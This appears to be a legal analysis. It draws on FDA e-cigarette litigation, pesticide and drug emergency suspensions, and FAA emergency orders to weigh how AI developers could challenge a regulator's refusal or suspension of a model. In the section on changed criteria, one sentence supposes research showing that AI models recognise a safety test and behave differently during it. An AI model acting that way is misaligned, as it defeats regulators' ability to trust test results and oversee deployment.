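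### From the refusal to the Supreme Court

Triton Distribution (the trade name of Wages and White Lion Investments) and Vapetasia make flavoured liquids for refillable e-cigarettes. The FDA refused their applications in September 2021. According to Vaping360's *FDA Petitions Supreme Court to Review Triton Decision*, Triton filed its challenge on 6 October in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

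| Date | Court | Result | Months from filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Fifth Circuit, three judges | Refusal stayed | Under 1 |
| 18 July 2022 | Fifth Circuit, three judges | FDA wins by two votes to one | 9 |
| 3 January 2024 | Full Fifth Circuit | Companies win by ten votes to six | 27 |
| 2 April 2025 | Supreme Court | FDA wins the main argument unanimously; case sent back | 42 |
| 9 June 2026 | Fifth Circuit | Argument on the remaining issues | 56 |

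The Supreme Court ruled just under three and a half years after Triton filed, and its ruling did not end the case. The full Fifth Circuit accounted for much of that time, taking six months to grant rehearing and almost another year to decide.

The first three judges to consider Triton's case quickly stayed the FDA's refusal. National Law Review's *FDA Scores Win in Wages, but Industry Eyes Fifth Circuit Remand* (2025) says they thought the refusal was probably arbitrary and accused the FDA of a "surprise switcheroo". The stay did not authorize Triton's products, but it suspended a decision that threatened an existing business. A stay could help an AI developer in the same way if its model was already in use when an approval law took effect.

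The second panel read the same documents and found that the FDA had never promised to accept the kind of evidence Triton submitted. The full court disagreed. Judge Andrew Oldham wrote that the FDA had sent the companies on a "wild goose chase" by changing its requirements without notice and then ignoring part of their applications.

### Whether the FDA changed its criteria

The companies had some reason to feel misled. In a presentation at a public meeting in 2018, the FDA told manufacturers that "no specific studies" would be required. In guidance the next year, the agency said that it did not expect long-term studies and that applicants could use alternatives such as reviews of published research.

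On 9 July 2021, ten months after the application deadline, an internal FDA memo described a much stricter approach. An application would have a "fatal flaw" if it contained neither a randomized controlled trial, which assigns people to different products by chance, nor a longitudinal cohort study, which follows the same people over time. In a second memo, on 17 August, the FDA said other strong evidence could also count. It withdrew this memo eight days later, just before it refused the two companies' applications.

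The FDA said in its refusals that the companies lacked reliable evidence that their flavoured products benefited adult smokers more than tobacco-flavoured ones did. It reasoned that sweet flavours attract teenagers, so a sweet product had to offer adults some extra benefit to justify the risk. Both companies had relied on a review of published research, but the review concluded that there was too little evidence to say whether flavours help people stop smoking. Vapetasia also submitted a survey in which 83% of respondents said e-cigarettes had helped them quit. The FDA replied that the survey was not adequately tied to Vapetasia's own flavours.

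The U.S. Supreme Court judged the dispute under its change-in-position doctrine. A court first asks whether the agency changed an existing policy. If it did, the agency must show that it knew it was changing the policy, give good reasons, and consider any serious reliance on the old policy. It does not have to prove that the new policy is better.

Justice Samuel Alito, writing for all nine justices, found no change in the evidence the FDA required. The agency had said that various kinds of study might be enough but had never committed to accepting any of them, and it had warned that literature reviews were "a less robust form of support". The FDA had not explicitly told applicants in its guidance to compare sweet flavours with tobacco flavours, but Alito thought the requirement followed naturally from its advice to compare products and its concern about flavours that appeal to the young.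 He also noted that the companies had tried to make such comparisons in their applications.

His treatment of the July memo is less convincing. The companies noted that the FDA had rejected every flavoured product until well after it refused theirs, as one would expect if staff were applying the "fatal flaw" test. The FDA said the memo had played no part. The justices accepted this because courts presume that officials act properly unless a challenger makes a "strong showing" of bad faith, which a company can seldom do without access to the agency's internal discussions.

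Alito criticized the FDA as an agency "feeling its way toward a final stance" and unable or unwilling to say exactly what it wanted. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but not with that description. She thought the FDA had reasonably allowed some flexibility and that, given the risk to young people, applicants should have expected to need rigorous evidence.

After *Wages*, an agency has a good reason to keep its guidance vague. Suppose an AI regulator says that a developer can show its model is safe using "written tests or other suitable evidence", and then refuses a model because the developer did not run a laboratory trial with beginners. The developer would probably lose in court, since the regulator never said written tests would be enough. The developer would have a much stronger case if the guidance had named a specific test and a passing score, and the model had passed.

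The regulator could still win that case by admitting the change and explaining it, perhaps by citing new research that models recognize the test and behave differently during it. AI regulators will often have reasons like this, because models and testing methods change quickly. The regulator could also argue that nobody had relied on the old guidance for long. Alito contrasted the e-cigarette makers with an industry that had depended on a policy for decades, and no guidance on testing frontier models is likely to last that long. A developer could respond that it had spent months and millions of dollars on the tests the agency recommended, but it is unclear whether a court would accept that as serious reliance. The justices also assumed, without deciding, that the doctrine applies to non-binding guidance.

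Developers whose AI models are disapproved will probably often complain that the agency changed its test criteria, but the complaint will succeed only if the agency had first committed itself to definite criteria. Congress could help by requiring the agency to publish its criteria and to judge each model by those in force when the developer applied, with an exception for newly discovered dangers.

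### The marketing plans and harmless error

The companies had a better argument about their marketing plans. The FDA had said that these plans, which describe how a company will keep its products away from children, would be "critical" to its review. Triton and Vapetasia proposed age checks, quantity limits and rules for retailers. The FDA then decided "for the sake of efficiency" not to evaluate the plans, because no plan it had seen from any company had reduced the products' appeal to young people enough.

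By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the FDA no longer disputed that this was an error. It argued that the error was harmless because the agency had since read nearly identical plans from other companies and refused their products too.

A court can normally uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave at the time, so it sends a flawed decision back even if it suspects the result will be the same. This conflicts with the APA's instruction that judges take account of whether an error did any harm. The full Fifth Circuit had held that an error is harmless only if the law would have required the agency to reach the same result anyway. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that test as too strict, because a decision that rests on many findings can also stand if one finding was mistaken but clearly made no difference. Alito also doubted the FDA's position, because the agency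 had not cited any Supreme Court case in which a later decision proved that an earlier legal error was harmless. He left the question to the Fifth Circuit.

The same dispute could easily arise over an AI model's safeguards. An agency might refuse a model after testing it with the safeguards off, without reading the developer's plan to monitor users and block dangerous requests. Its lawyers could later say that the agency had rejected similar plans from three other companies. The developer would be in a stronger position if it had explained in its application how its safeguards differed from the rejected ones, because the agency could not then treat the plans as interchangeable.

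### What happened on remand

The Fifth Circuit did not hear argument again until 14 months after the Supreme Court's decision. The companies now relied on an argument that the justices had expressly left undecided. They said that the required comparison with tobacco flavours was a general rule, so the FDA should have published a draft and considered public comments before applying it. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Open to E-Cig Makers’ Claim That FDA Skipped Rules* (2026) reported that the judges seemed receptive. One said that the FDA's approach "squawks like a rule", according to Law360's *Wages and White Lion Invest v. FDA*.

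A different Fifth Circuit panel accepted this argument in *NicQuid* on 19 August 2026 and cancelled the FDA's refusals in seven combined cases. Judge Jerry Smith noted that the FDA had applied the comparison to more than a million products and that its internal memos appeared to leave staff no discretion. Officials had also settled the policy in private before applying it to individual companies. Smith added that an agency cannot create a binding general rule through informal licensing decisions, in which the company gets no hearing.

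That last point may be rejected on appeal. In *Wages*, Alito repeated that agencies are generally free to develop standards either through rules or case by case. Two months before *NicQuid*, another Fifth Circuit panel rejected a related claim under the Tobacco Control Act's own rulemaking provisions. According to the FDA Law Blog, those judges thought the FDA had simply interpreted the Act's public-health test more narrowly for flavoured products.

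An AI agency that applied one unpublished threshold to every model could face the same objection. The number of refusals was some of the strongest evidence against the FDA. The AI agency would have a better defence, because there are at most a few dozen frontier models and officials could plausibly say they had judged each on its own facts.

Even in *NicQuid*, the companies did not win permission to sell their products. *Fifth Circuit Vacates FDA PMTA Denials, Reinforces APA Limits on Informal Adjudication*, by Keller and Heckman, the law firm that represented them, says the applications go back to the FDA. The agency can drop the comparison requirement, adopt it again after public comment, or take another approach. The FDA makes the new decision because Congress gave it, not the courts, the job of deciding whether a product is appropriate for public health.

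NicQuid applied in 2020 and was waiting for a decision again six years later. A flavored e-liquid may still sell after that long, but a language model from 2020 would have very few users. A developer that won its case would therefore need the court to set a short deadline for the new decision. Otherwise the agency could take months to reconsider an outdated model.

### Choosing a court

The outcome depended heavily on where a company sued. A National Law Review article by lawyers at Keller and Heckman lists six circuits that upheld the FDA's refusals: the DC, Second, Third, Fourth, Ninth and Tenth. The Fifth and Eleventh set some refusals aside. This tally is of courts rather than cases, but it shows why a manufacturer would want to sue in the Fifth Circuit.

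R.J. Reynolds Vapor is a North Carolina company, and North Carolina is in the Fourth Circuit, which had sided with the FDA. After the FDA refused to authorize the company's Vuse Alto products, the company and several retailers filed in the Fifth Circuit, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Food and Drug Administration v. R.J. Reynolds Vapor* describes. The FDA objected that the retailers had no right to sue. If the court had agreed, the company would have had no co-petitioner based in the Fifth Circuit.

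The Supreme Court ruled for Reynolds in June 2025, by seven votes to two. It held that the review clause, which lets "any person adversely affected" by a refusal sue, covers shops that can no longer sell the product. The justices did not decide whether each company in a joint case must have its own connection to the court where they sue. In *NicQuid*, the Fifth Circuit held that one company's connection is enough, and allowed a manufacturer based elsewhere to rely on a Texas retailer. Unless the Supreme Court disagrees, an e-cigarette maker anywhere in the country can now sue in the Fifth Circuit if a shop there joins the case.

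AI developers would find this even easier, because a popular model has business customers in every state. Under a clause like section 387l, a San Francisco developer could sue in Texas alongside a local software company whose products are built on the model. A customer such as Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June export controls, could also sue alone if the developer did not want to antagonize the agency. Neither would be possible under the drug statute, because only the applicant can appeal.

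There is a reasonable case for letting customers sue, since a refusal can damage their businesses and the developer may prefer to negotiate rather than sue. But if developers can also choose among a dozen courts, they will go to the one most sceptical of the agency, and a single regional court could set national policy on dangerous models. Congress could avoid this by letting customers sue but sending every case to the same court, although developers would then have no alternative if that court tended to side with the government.

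## Emergency suspension of pesticides and drugs

The e-cigarette makers could mostly keep selling while the FDA considered their applications. A company's problem is more urgent when an agency decides that a product already on sale is too dangerous to stay on the market until a hearing. Congress has given federal officials emergency powers to suspend pesticides and drugs in such cases. The pesticide law is a useful comparison for AI because it lets the manufacturer go to court as soon as the suspension takes effect, whereas the FRONTIER Act would bar early review.

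### Two kinds of pesticide suspension

A company must register a pesticide with the EPA before selling it. The EPA can later cancel the registration if the pesticide's risks outweigh its benefits, but a contested cancellation can take well over a year. A suspension stops sales and use in the meantime. To order one, the EPA must find an "imminent hazard", which usually means that continued use during the cancellation proceedings would probably do more harm than good.

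In an ordinary suspension, the hearing comes first. Section 136d(c) of Title 7, in the U.S. Code's *Administrative review; suspension*, sets these deadlines:

- The manufacturer has five days from receiving the EPA's notice to request a hearing.
- The hearing must start within five days of the request, unless both sides agree to a later date.
- The presiding officer has ten days after the evidence closes to recommend findings.
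- The head of the EPA then has seven days to issue a final order.

These periods add up to 27 days, but the statute doesn't limit how long the parties can take to present evidence. In 2024 the EPA assumed the whole process would last about four months. The pesticide stays on sale during that time. If no manufacturer requests a hearing within the five days, the suspension takes effect and no court can review it.

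If the EPA finds that there is no time for a hearing, it can issue an emergency order suspending the pesticide immediately and without notice. The manufacturer can then request the same hearing, on the same deadlines, but its product is off the market while it waits. The order lapses after 90 days unless the EPA has issued a notice that it intends to cancel the registration, in which case the suspension can continue for as long as the cancellation takes.

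The manufacturer can also challenge an emergency order in a federal district court without waiting for the hearing. The judge considers only whether the order was arbitrary, capricious or an abuse of discretion, much as under the APA, and whether the EPA followed the procedures the law requires. Filing suit doesn't pause the order, and the statute sets no deadline for a ruling. A customer can sue only if the manufacturer agrees. Under a similar clause, Legion LegalTech would have needed Anthropic's consent to challenge the June export controls.

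Congress added this early review in 1972. Under the previous law, a federal appeals court had required the maker of a mercury seed treatment to finish the agency's process before suing. *Non-Reviewability of Emergency Suspension Powers* (Sandler, 1971) discusses that decision.

### How soon is "imminent"?

The DC Circuit held in 1972 that a hazard is imminent if serious harm is substantially likely during "the year or two" that cancellation would realistically take, even if it isn't a crisis. So the slower the agency's ordinary process, the more distant a danger can be and still count as imminent.

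The agency in the earlier virology example, which read "imminent" as within a year of a model's release, could cite the pesticide cases if its ordinary procedure for withdrawing a model took a year. The developer could reply that the pesticide statute defines an imminent hazard by the length of the proceedings, so those cases are weak evidence of what "imminent" means in a law without that definition.

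### *Dow Chemical v. Blum*

The EPA first used its emergency power on 28 February 1979, against two weedkillers made mainly by Dow Chemical. It banned 2,4,5-T from forests, pastures and rights-of-way, and a related product, Silvex, from those places and several others, including gardens. It believed spraying put pregnant women at immediate risk of miscarriage. Both products contained traces of TCDD, a dioxin that harmed the foetuses of laboratory animals at extremely low doses.

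The EPA acted when it did because of a new study of women in Oregon. In 1978 nine women living around Alsea, in the state's coastal forests, blamed their miscarriages on spraying. The EPA sent their questionnaire answers to ten reviewers, mostly obstetricians and gynaecologists, who all concluded that the data didn't show a causal link. It then asked researchers at Colorado State University for a larger study, which became known as Alsea II.

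The researchers used six years of records from seven hospitals to compare the number of women treated for miscarriages with the number of live births. The ratio was significantly higher in the sprayed region than in a comparison area in eastern Oregon or a nearby city. It peaked in June and tended to rise two or three months after spraying. The researchers warned that "correlation does not necessarily mean causation".

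Dow and 20 other manufacturers and users sued on 6 March. They argued that the study had serious flaws:

- It counted only miscarriages treated in hospital, and doctors in the sprayed region might have sent more of their patients there.
- It left out hospitals in Idaho that treated many women from the comparison area.
- It included emergency-room data from one hospital but not from all of them.
- A simpler statistical test found no significant link, and much of the apparent effect came from a single month, June 1976.
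- A 1976 industrial accident at Seveso, in Italy, had exposed people to large amounts of TCDD without an obvious rise in miscarriages. One of the EPA's own experts agreed that there should have been a rise if Alsea II was right.

Judge James Harvey, of the federal district court in Michigan, refused an immediate stay the day after Dow filed, but he gave the company an unusually full hearing for such a fast case. He ordered the EPA to hand over documents and let Dow question junior officials about what the administrative record contained. The EPA wanted him to look only at that record, but he heard witnesses for four days in April. He ruled on the 12th, 37 days after Dow sued.

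Harvey (1979), in *Dow Chemical Co. v. Blum*, compared an emergency suspension to a temporary restraining order. He decided that there is an emergency if serious harm is substantially likely during the three or four months that a suspension hearing would take. He listed five factors: how serious, immediate and probable the harm was, how much the public would gain from continued use in those months, and what information the EPA had when it acted. He adopted most of the EPA's own definition of an emergency, relying partly on the kind of deference that *Loper Bright* has since ended.

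Harvey accepted that several of Dow's criticisms put the study's conclusions in serious doubt. But he dismissed many of them as speculation because Dow had no figures of its own, such as figures showing that women in the two regions went to hospital at different rates. He also excused the EPA's reliance on hospital records, since a fuller study would not have been ready in time for the March spraying season. The evidence against Silvex was weaker, because nobody had studied its effect on miscarriages and the EPA had reasoned mainly from its chemical similarity to 2,4,5-T and from the animal tests. Harvey called this evidence "minimal" but upheld the ban.

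The legal test was very hard for Dow to meet. Harvey thought a challenger apparently had to show "a complete lack of foundation" for the agency's conclusions. He took this from a footnote in the phenformin case, but the judge there had said only that such a showing would arguably be enough to win, not that it was required. The Supreme Court was less forgiving of uncertain evidence in *State Farm* four years later.

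Harvey refused the stay "with great reluctance" and said that he would not have ordered the suspensions himself on this evidence.

Dow might do better today. It argued that the EPA failed to answer criticisms of Alsea II from the agency's own staff and contractors. Harvey rejected that argument in a footnote, noting that nobody had testified about it. After *State Farm* and *Ohio v. EPA*, the argument would probably be one of Dow's strongest.

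An AI developer could also produce its own figures faster than Dow could, since Dow had no time to run a competing study of miscarriages. But many judges would be less willing than Judge Harvey to consider evidence outside the administrative record.

### The growers who won

The EPA lost a similar case in 1987. In October 1986 it had suspended about 300 products containing dinoseb, another weedkiller, because it feared birth defects in the children of exposed women and sterility in exposed men. Four manufacturers requested a hearing but withdrew within two weeks, according to the Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Respondent in Opposition* (1989). Fruit and vegetable growers in the Pacific Northwest sued in April 1987.

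A federal judge in Oregon ruled for the growers 12 days after they filed (ELR, *Love v. Thomas*, 1987). He found the suspension arbitrary because the EPA had very little information about how much growers in the region needed dinoseb. He let them use it under safety conditions he wrote himself.

In January 1988 a divided appeals court agreed that the EPA had made a mistake but cancelled the injunction, because the statute allowed the judge only to stay the suspension, not to write new conditions for using the pesticide. A similar clause in an AI law could be a serious problem for a developer. A judge might be willing to let a model run with questions about viruses blocked, but not to restore full service. If the judge could only stay the ban or leave it in place, the judge might well leave it in place.

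The government also argued that the growers had no right to sue because the manufacturers had given up their hearing. The appeals court disagreed, holding that the rule making some suspensions unreviewable applies only to ordinary ones. The Justice Department called this plainly wrong but didn't ask the Supreme Court to take the case. It acknowledged that the ruling might sometimes make the EPA less willing to issue emergency orders, though it thought the effect would vary from case to case.

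### DCPA, 2024

The EPA didn't issue another emergency suspension for almost 40 years. In August 2024 it suspended DCPA, a weedkiller sold as Dacthal and used mainly on crops such as broccoli, cabbage and onions. The only manufacturer was AMVAC, a subsidiary of American Vanguard.

The main evidence was a rat study that AMVAC had conducted on the EPA's instructions. DCPA lowered thyroid hormones in rat foetuses at a tenth of a dose that caused no thyroid problems in their mothers. In people, such changes before birth can permanently impair brain development. The EPA estimated that some pregnant workers could receive four to 20 times the amount it considered safe for their unborn children (EPA (2024)).

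In its order, published in the Federal Register (2024), the EPA worked through Harvey's five factors and examined the benefits of DCPA crop by crop. It found that growers of crops such as kale and bok choy could lose up to 20% of their revenue, but that consumers would hardly notice. The EPA, which had probably learned from losing the growers' appeal, cited that case for the view that a "rough and ready balancing" of risks and benefits was enough.

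AMVAC had stopped selling DCPA in April 2024 and had proposed strict limits on its use. The EPA accepted that these would protect people living near the fields and workers entering them after spraying. For workers who mixed or sprayed the product, a daily limit would have produced a safety margin of 98, just below the EPA's target of 100. The EPA rejected the proposal because nobody could reliably check how much each worker handled. Growers also still had stocks they could lawfully use under the old label. An AI agency could similarly object to a developer's promise to monitor its users, even if it agreed that the monitoring would work if done properly.

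AMVAC could have questioned in court why the EPA was only now declaring an emergency, when it had received the study two years earlier and published its risk assessment in May 2023. But the company did not contest the suspension. In a letter that reached the EPA on 19 August, 13 days after the announcement, it said it would cancel its remaining registrations (EPA (2024)). The cancellation became final in October.

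American Vanguard said it still questioned the EPA's conclusions, complaining in a statement carried by AgroPages that the agency had relied on one rodent study and on potential harm, with no reported injuries. In 2022, though, AMVAC and growers had appealed when the EPA proposed to suspend DCPA because required studies were missing, according to Rutgers' *Update on Status of Dacthal Herbicide*. That time, the hearing came before the suspension. The different procedure may have affected AMVAC's decision in 2024, but so may the evidence, since it is much harder to defend a product that might harm unborn children than to argue over missing studies.

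### Phenformin and *Forsham v. Califano*

Section 355(e) of Title 21 gives the Secretary of Health and Human Services the equivalent power over drugs. If the Secretary finds "an imminent hazard to the public health", he or she can suspend a drug's approval immediately, but must promptly notify the manufacturer and offer an expedited hearing. The Secretary can't delegate this decision, even to the FDA.

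Joseph Califano used the power for the first time in July 1977, against phenformin, a drug that lowered blood sugar in some adults with diabetes. It could also cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of the patients who developed it. FDA staff estimated that between four and 60 patients a month would die while the ordinary withdrawal process continued, which could take another six to 12 months. Califano considered five things:

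1. how severe the harm could be during that process;
2. how likely the drug was to cause it in that time;
3. the risk to current patients of losing the drug, given the other treatments available;
4. how likely the ordinary process was to end in withdrawal;
5. whether anything else could protect the public.

The fourth criterion would be worth copying in an AI law because it discourages an agency from suspending a product that it will probably have to allow back on the market.

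Seven doctors and six patients sued in the DC district court, but none of the manufacturers joined them. The plaintiffs argued that Congress had meant the power for a crisis, and cited a 1962 Senate report that reserved it for "the exceptional case of an emergency". They also pointed out that much of the data was old, and objected that Califano had given sellers 90 days to stop general marketing.

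In *Memorandum and Order*, Judge Howard Corcoran refused a preliminary injunction on 21 October, two days before that period ended and 53 days after the suit began. He applied the DC Circuit's reading of "imminent hazard" from the pesticide cases, even though the drug statute did not define the phrase. An AI developer therefore can't be confident that a court would limit those cases to pesticides.

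He also accepted that an agency can find an imminent hazard in old data if it has only recently worked out how serious the danger is. FDA staff had reanalysed the phenformin data after a public hearing in May. It did not matter that respected scientists disagreed about the drug, or that Califano had not acted against other drugs that might be equally dangerous. The last point would be relevant to a dispute like the one over Fable 5, in which Anthropic said that rival models could find the same software flaws.

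Corcoran was most troubled by the harm to patients who would lose a drug they relied on, but he thought the deaths it might cause outweighed that harm. He approved the 90-day delay and a scheme to keep supplying the few patients who needed phenformin most. In his view, the power to suspend a drug immediately included the power to withdraw it gradually. An AI agency with similar powers could, for example, let hospitals keep using a suspended model while they found a replacement.

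The evidence against phenformin was much stronger than the evidence against 2,4,5-T. An FDA advisory committee had unanimously recommended withdrawing phenformin, and it was no longer sold in Canada or Norway. According to a footnote in *Forsham v. Califano*, four of the 13 plaintiffs had also testified at the May hearing, so they had been able to argue their case before the drug was suspended. The ruling is therefore a poor guide to how a court would treat a suspension based on one disputed test.

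### Does early review protect the company?

There are very few cases to judge from. The EPA appears to have used its emergency power in only four disputes since 1972, including one over the fumigant ethylene dibromide in the early 1980s. Phenformin appears to be the only drug a Secretary has suspended as an imminent hazard.

| Product | Order | Who sued | Days from filing to first ruling on the merits or interim relief after a hearing | Result |
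|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phenformin | July 1977 | Doctors and patients | 53 | Injunction refused |
| 2,4,5-T and Silvex | February 1979 | Dow, other manufacturers and users | 37 | Stay refused |
| Dinoseb | October 1986 | Growers | 12 | Growers won; injunction later cancelled |
| DCPA | August 2024 | No known suit | None | Manufacturer gave up its registrations |

None of the manufacturers in the table got its product back on the market through the courts, which suggests that early review mainly confirms what the agency has already done. Harvey's decision is the best evidence of this, since he disagreed with the EPA and upheld its order anyway. He also excused the gaps in the EPA's study because the agency had been short of time, but did not excuse Dow's lack of data for the same reason. Any developer that challenges an emergency order within days could also be held to account for data it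 had no time to gather.

A counterargument is that the prospect of review makes an agency prepare its case more carefully. Within six weeks of the order, Dow had the EPA's documents and had questioned the evidence in open court. Anthropic had no comparable opportunity in June 2026. The EPA's detailed account of benefits in 2024 also suggests that the growers' victory changed how the agency wrote its orders. Fear of another defeat may help explain why the agency waited so long to issue an emergency order, although manufacturers often make such orders unnecessary by withdrawing dangerous pesticides voluntarily.

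The manufacturers' record in court is also less bad than it looks, because they seldom fought the suspensions. The dinoseb makers dropped their hearing requests, and AMVAC had already stopped selling DCPA, so neither case shows what a determined company could have achieved. An AI developer whose main product was offline would have more reason to fight.

On this limited evidence, early review protects much better against an agency that ignores something the law requires it to consider than against one that considers everything but acts on weak evidence. The growers won because the pesticide law requires the EPA to weigh benefits against risks, and the agency had barely looked at the benefits. If Congress made danger the only condition for suspending an AI model, a developer could not make that argument.

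A stricter test would protect companies better, but it would shift some of the risk to the public. If Harvey had followed his own judgement, spraying would have resumed in the spring of 1979, and pregnant women would have been put at risk if Alsea II was right. Congress could instead require the agency to persuade a judge before suspending a product, as in imminent-hazard lawsuits under consumer product law, but a dangerous product would stay on sale until the judge ruled.

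## Emergency orders in aviation and the independent safety board

Dow could challenge the weedkiller suspension before the EPA itself or before a judge with no training in toxicology. In US aviation, by contrast, appeals go first to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency best known for investigating crashes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues the certificates that pilots, mechanics, airlines and aircraft makers need, and a holder can appeal to the board if the FAA suspends or revokes one. A court can review the case only after the board has decided.

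### The 60-day procedure

In an ordinary case, the FAA must give the certificate holder its reasons and let the holder respond before it acts. If the holder then appeals, section 44709(e) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code suspends the order until the board decides, so a pilot can keep flying. Under the APA, by contrast, a challenger must obtain a stay to suspend the order.

The FAA can avoid this automatic stay by telling the board that there is an emergency and that safety requires the order to take effect immediately. The holder still learns the charges but can answer them only after losing the certificate.

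The holder then has 48 hours to ask the board to review whether an emergency exists, and the board has five days to rule. If it finds no emergency, it must stay the order while the appeal continues. Meanwhile, the board must decide the appeal itself within 60 days of filing.

The eCFR's *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings* sets out the board's procedure. The petition challenging the FAA's finding of an emergency can be a simple letter, and the FAA has two days to reply. One of the board's administrative law judges decides the petition without a hearing, and the holder can't appeal that ruling to the board's members. Weekends and holidays don't count at this stage. On the appeal itself, the law judge must hold a hearing within 30 days and announce a decision at the end of the hearing. The loser then has two days to appeal to the members.

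At the hearing the FAA has to prove its case, and the board doesn't have to accept the FAA's findings of fact. Review of the facts is therefore close to de novo, but by a specialist tribunal instead of a court. The board can also modify an order or replace it with a fine, options the judge in the dinoseb case didn't have.

### What is left for the courts

A holder who loses before the board has 60 days to petition the DC Circuit or the federal appeals court for the area where the holder lives or has its principal place of business. Under 49 U.S.C. § 46110 (*Judicial review*), the court can grant interim relief for "good cause" but has no deadline for a ruling. The court will normally consider only objections that the holder has already raised.

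Under section 44709(f), the board's findings of fact are conclusive if substantial evidence supports them. The court therefore defers to the board on the facts rather than to the FAA. This helps a certificate holder who has won before the board, because the FAA can't easily reopen the facts. The FAA can go to court only if it decides that the board's ruling will significantly harm the FAA's work.

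A certificate holder who loses before the board faces the same obstacle. In March the Fifth Circuit (2026) upheld Hardwick's 150-day suspension. His lawyer conceded that substantial evidence supported the board's decision, so he could argue only that the penalty was arbitrary.

### Contesting the emergency

Before 2000, the board could not lift an emergency order while it considered the appeal. A holder who wanted faster relief had to persuade a court that the FAA had abused its discretion. Congress added the five-day review after the FAA grounded Bob Hoover, a celebrated air-show pilot whom several doctors had found fit to fly. AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”* reported that holders filed 24 petitions in the first six months and won none. Six failed for procedural reasons, such as leaving out a copy of the order.

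An aircraft dispatcher named Baird was among those who lost. The FAA had audited her college and found that its records didn't show she had completed enough training. She sent the agency certified details of her training and heard nothing for about five months, until it suspended her certificate by emergency order. William Fowler, the board's chief law judge, called the silence "quite dismaying" but upheld the order. He told AVweb that it was hard to think of any case in which he could grant a stay.

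Fowler had little choice, because the board's rules require the law judge to assume that the FAA's factual allegations are true. The judge asks only whether, on those facts, safety would probably suffer if the holder kept the certificate during the appeal. Holders can submit evidence about the urgency, and this occasionally works. In one case the NTSB described, the FAA accused a pilot of leaving a drug test before it was finished. He showed that he had passed another test at the same facility about three hours later, and the law judge granted his petition. The later result suggested that he was no immediate danger, although it didn't disprove the charge.

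Pilots' and airline groups asked the board to drop the assumption in 2012. A transport workers' union wanted the FAA to show a substantial likelihood of winning, much as a party seeking an injunction must. The National Air Transportation Association proposed that the board at least replace the assumption with a presumption in the FAA's favour that the holder could rebut. The board refused in NTSB's *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings* (2012), saying that its four law judges, who covered the whole country, couldn't hold a hearing and write a reasoned decision in five days. That is a good reason not to hear witnesses, but it doesn't explain why a judge can't reject an allegation that the documents plainly contradict.

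The board also interprets "emergency" broadly. Fowler held in 2000 that the word can describe a serious situation "without regard to time sensitivity". In that case the FAA had acted about 17 months after the last alleged violation. The pesticide cases treat a danger a year or two away as imminent, but even they require some link to time.

Such delays are common. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1998) found that in half the cases, the FAA took more than about four months after learning of a violation to issue an emergency order. In February 2026, the FAA (2026) issued an emergency order revoking the certificate of StarFlite Aviation, a Texas air carrier, because managers had allegedly falsified pilot training records between 2019 and 2024. Investigating false records takes time, and an unqualified pilot is dangerous however long the investigation lasts. But the emergency label also has tactical value.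 The pilots' association AOPA complains in *The FAA is declaring emergencies to get priority handling from the NTSB* that the FAA gains an advantage from the presumed facts and the short timetable.

AVweb's count is old, and the board has since relaxed its test slightly, so certificate holders may do better now. Figures on how whole cases ended are older still. GAO found that the FAA used 3,742 emergency orders in cases it closed between 1990 and 1997. More than three-quarters ended in a suspension or revocation, and fewer than 5% were dropped for lack of a violation or sufficient evidence. Companies did little better. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1991) counted 52 emergency revocations of small air carriers' certificates in just over four years, five of which were later overturned or reduced. These numbers don't establish whether review was too weak, since the FAA may have chosen strong cases.

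### Air Trek

Air Trek, a Florida air-ambulance company, was grounded for well over a year even though it won its case against the FAA. According to the aviation news service AIN (2009), five inspectors examined its operations for five days in May 2008, apparently after employees complained. The FAA suspended the company's certificate by emergency order on 23 May and replaced the suspension with an emergency revocation on 10 June.

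Law judge William Pope reversed the revocation in October, AIN's *NTSB Judge Reinstates Air Trek's Certificate* (2008) reported. He said the FAA was "inadequately prepared" and had failed to prove its case. The FAA appealed to the board's members, who rejected the appeal on 22 April 2009 and told both sides to work together to restore the certificate. Air Trek got it back on 20 August, nearly 15 months after the first order, according to FlightSource.

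The Air Trek case took far longer than 60 days. Certificate holders can waive the fast timetable to gain time to prepare, and Air Trek may have done so. But the NTSB warns that a holder who waives it still goes without the certificate until the appeal ends. An AI developer would face the same choice between a quick hearing with little time to prepare and a better-prepared one after its model had become outdated.

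AIN's *FAA Loses Appeal over air trek Award* (2010) reported that Air Trek recovered $120,169 in legal fees and expenses and that the FAA lost an appeal against paying them. Air Trek's co-owner said the company had lost millions. The statute allowing such awards excludes large companies, so a leading AI developer would not qualify.

The procedure can work much faster. In August 2007 the FAA revoked the pilot and mechanic certificates of charter company owner Michael Tarascio for allegedly falsifying maintenance logs. A law judge overturned the order in under five weeks, which AIN's *Regulations and Government* (2007) called unusual.

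### The Pilot's Bill of Rights

Until 2012, the board decided the facts for itself but had to accept the FAA's reading of aviation law, and its written guidance on penalties, unless they were arbitrary or unlawful. Congress removed that requirement in the *Pilot's Bill of Rights* (2012), 12 years before *Loper Bright* made a similar change in the courts. The lawyer Reigel (2014) explains in *NTSB No Longer “Bound By” FAA's Choice of Sanction* that law judges therefore no longer have to defer to the FAA's choice between suspending a certificate and revoking it.

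The Act also requires the FAA to give the holder the releasable parts of its investigative report. Under the board's October 2012 rules, law judges were to dismiss a case if the FAA withheld those parts without good cause. Dismissal is a much stronger remedy than Anthropic had in March 2026, when it waited 15 days for the determination behind its supply-chain designation. The FAA can still withhold internal memoranda, confidential sources and sensitive security information. In a dispute over an AI model, those exceptions could cover most of the useful material.

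The Act also lets individuals who lose before the board go to a federal district court, which must review the revocation independently, including the decision to make it immediate. This option is only for individuals, so a company like Air Trek would still have to use the appeals courts. The Act did not change the board's assumption about the FAA's allegations.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA doesn't have to use this procedure when it grounds a whole type of aircraft. On 13 March 2019, three days after the second of two crashes that together killed 346 people, it ordered US airlines to stop flying the Boeing 737 MAX and barred the aircraft from US airspace. The FAA used its general power to issue emergency safety orders and didn't suspend anyone's certificate, so nobody could appeal to the board. Boeing or an airline could have petitioned a court of appeals under section 46110, but the court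 would have deferred to the FAA's findings of fact and had no deadline to rule. Boeing publicly supported the grounding, which lasted 20 months.

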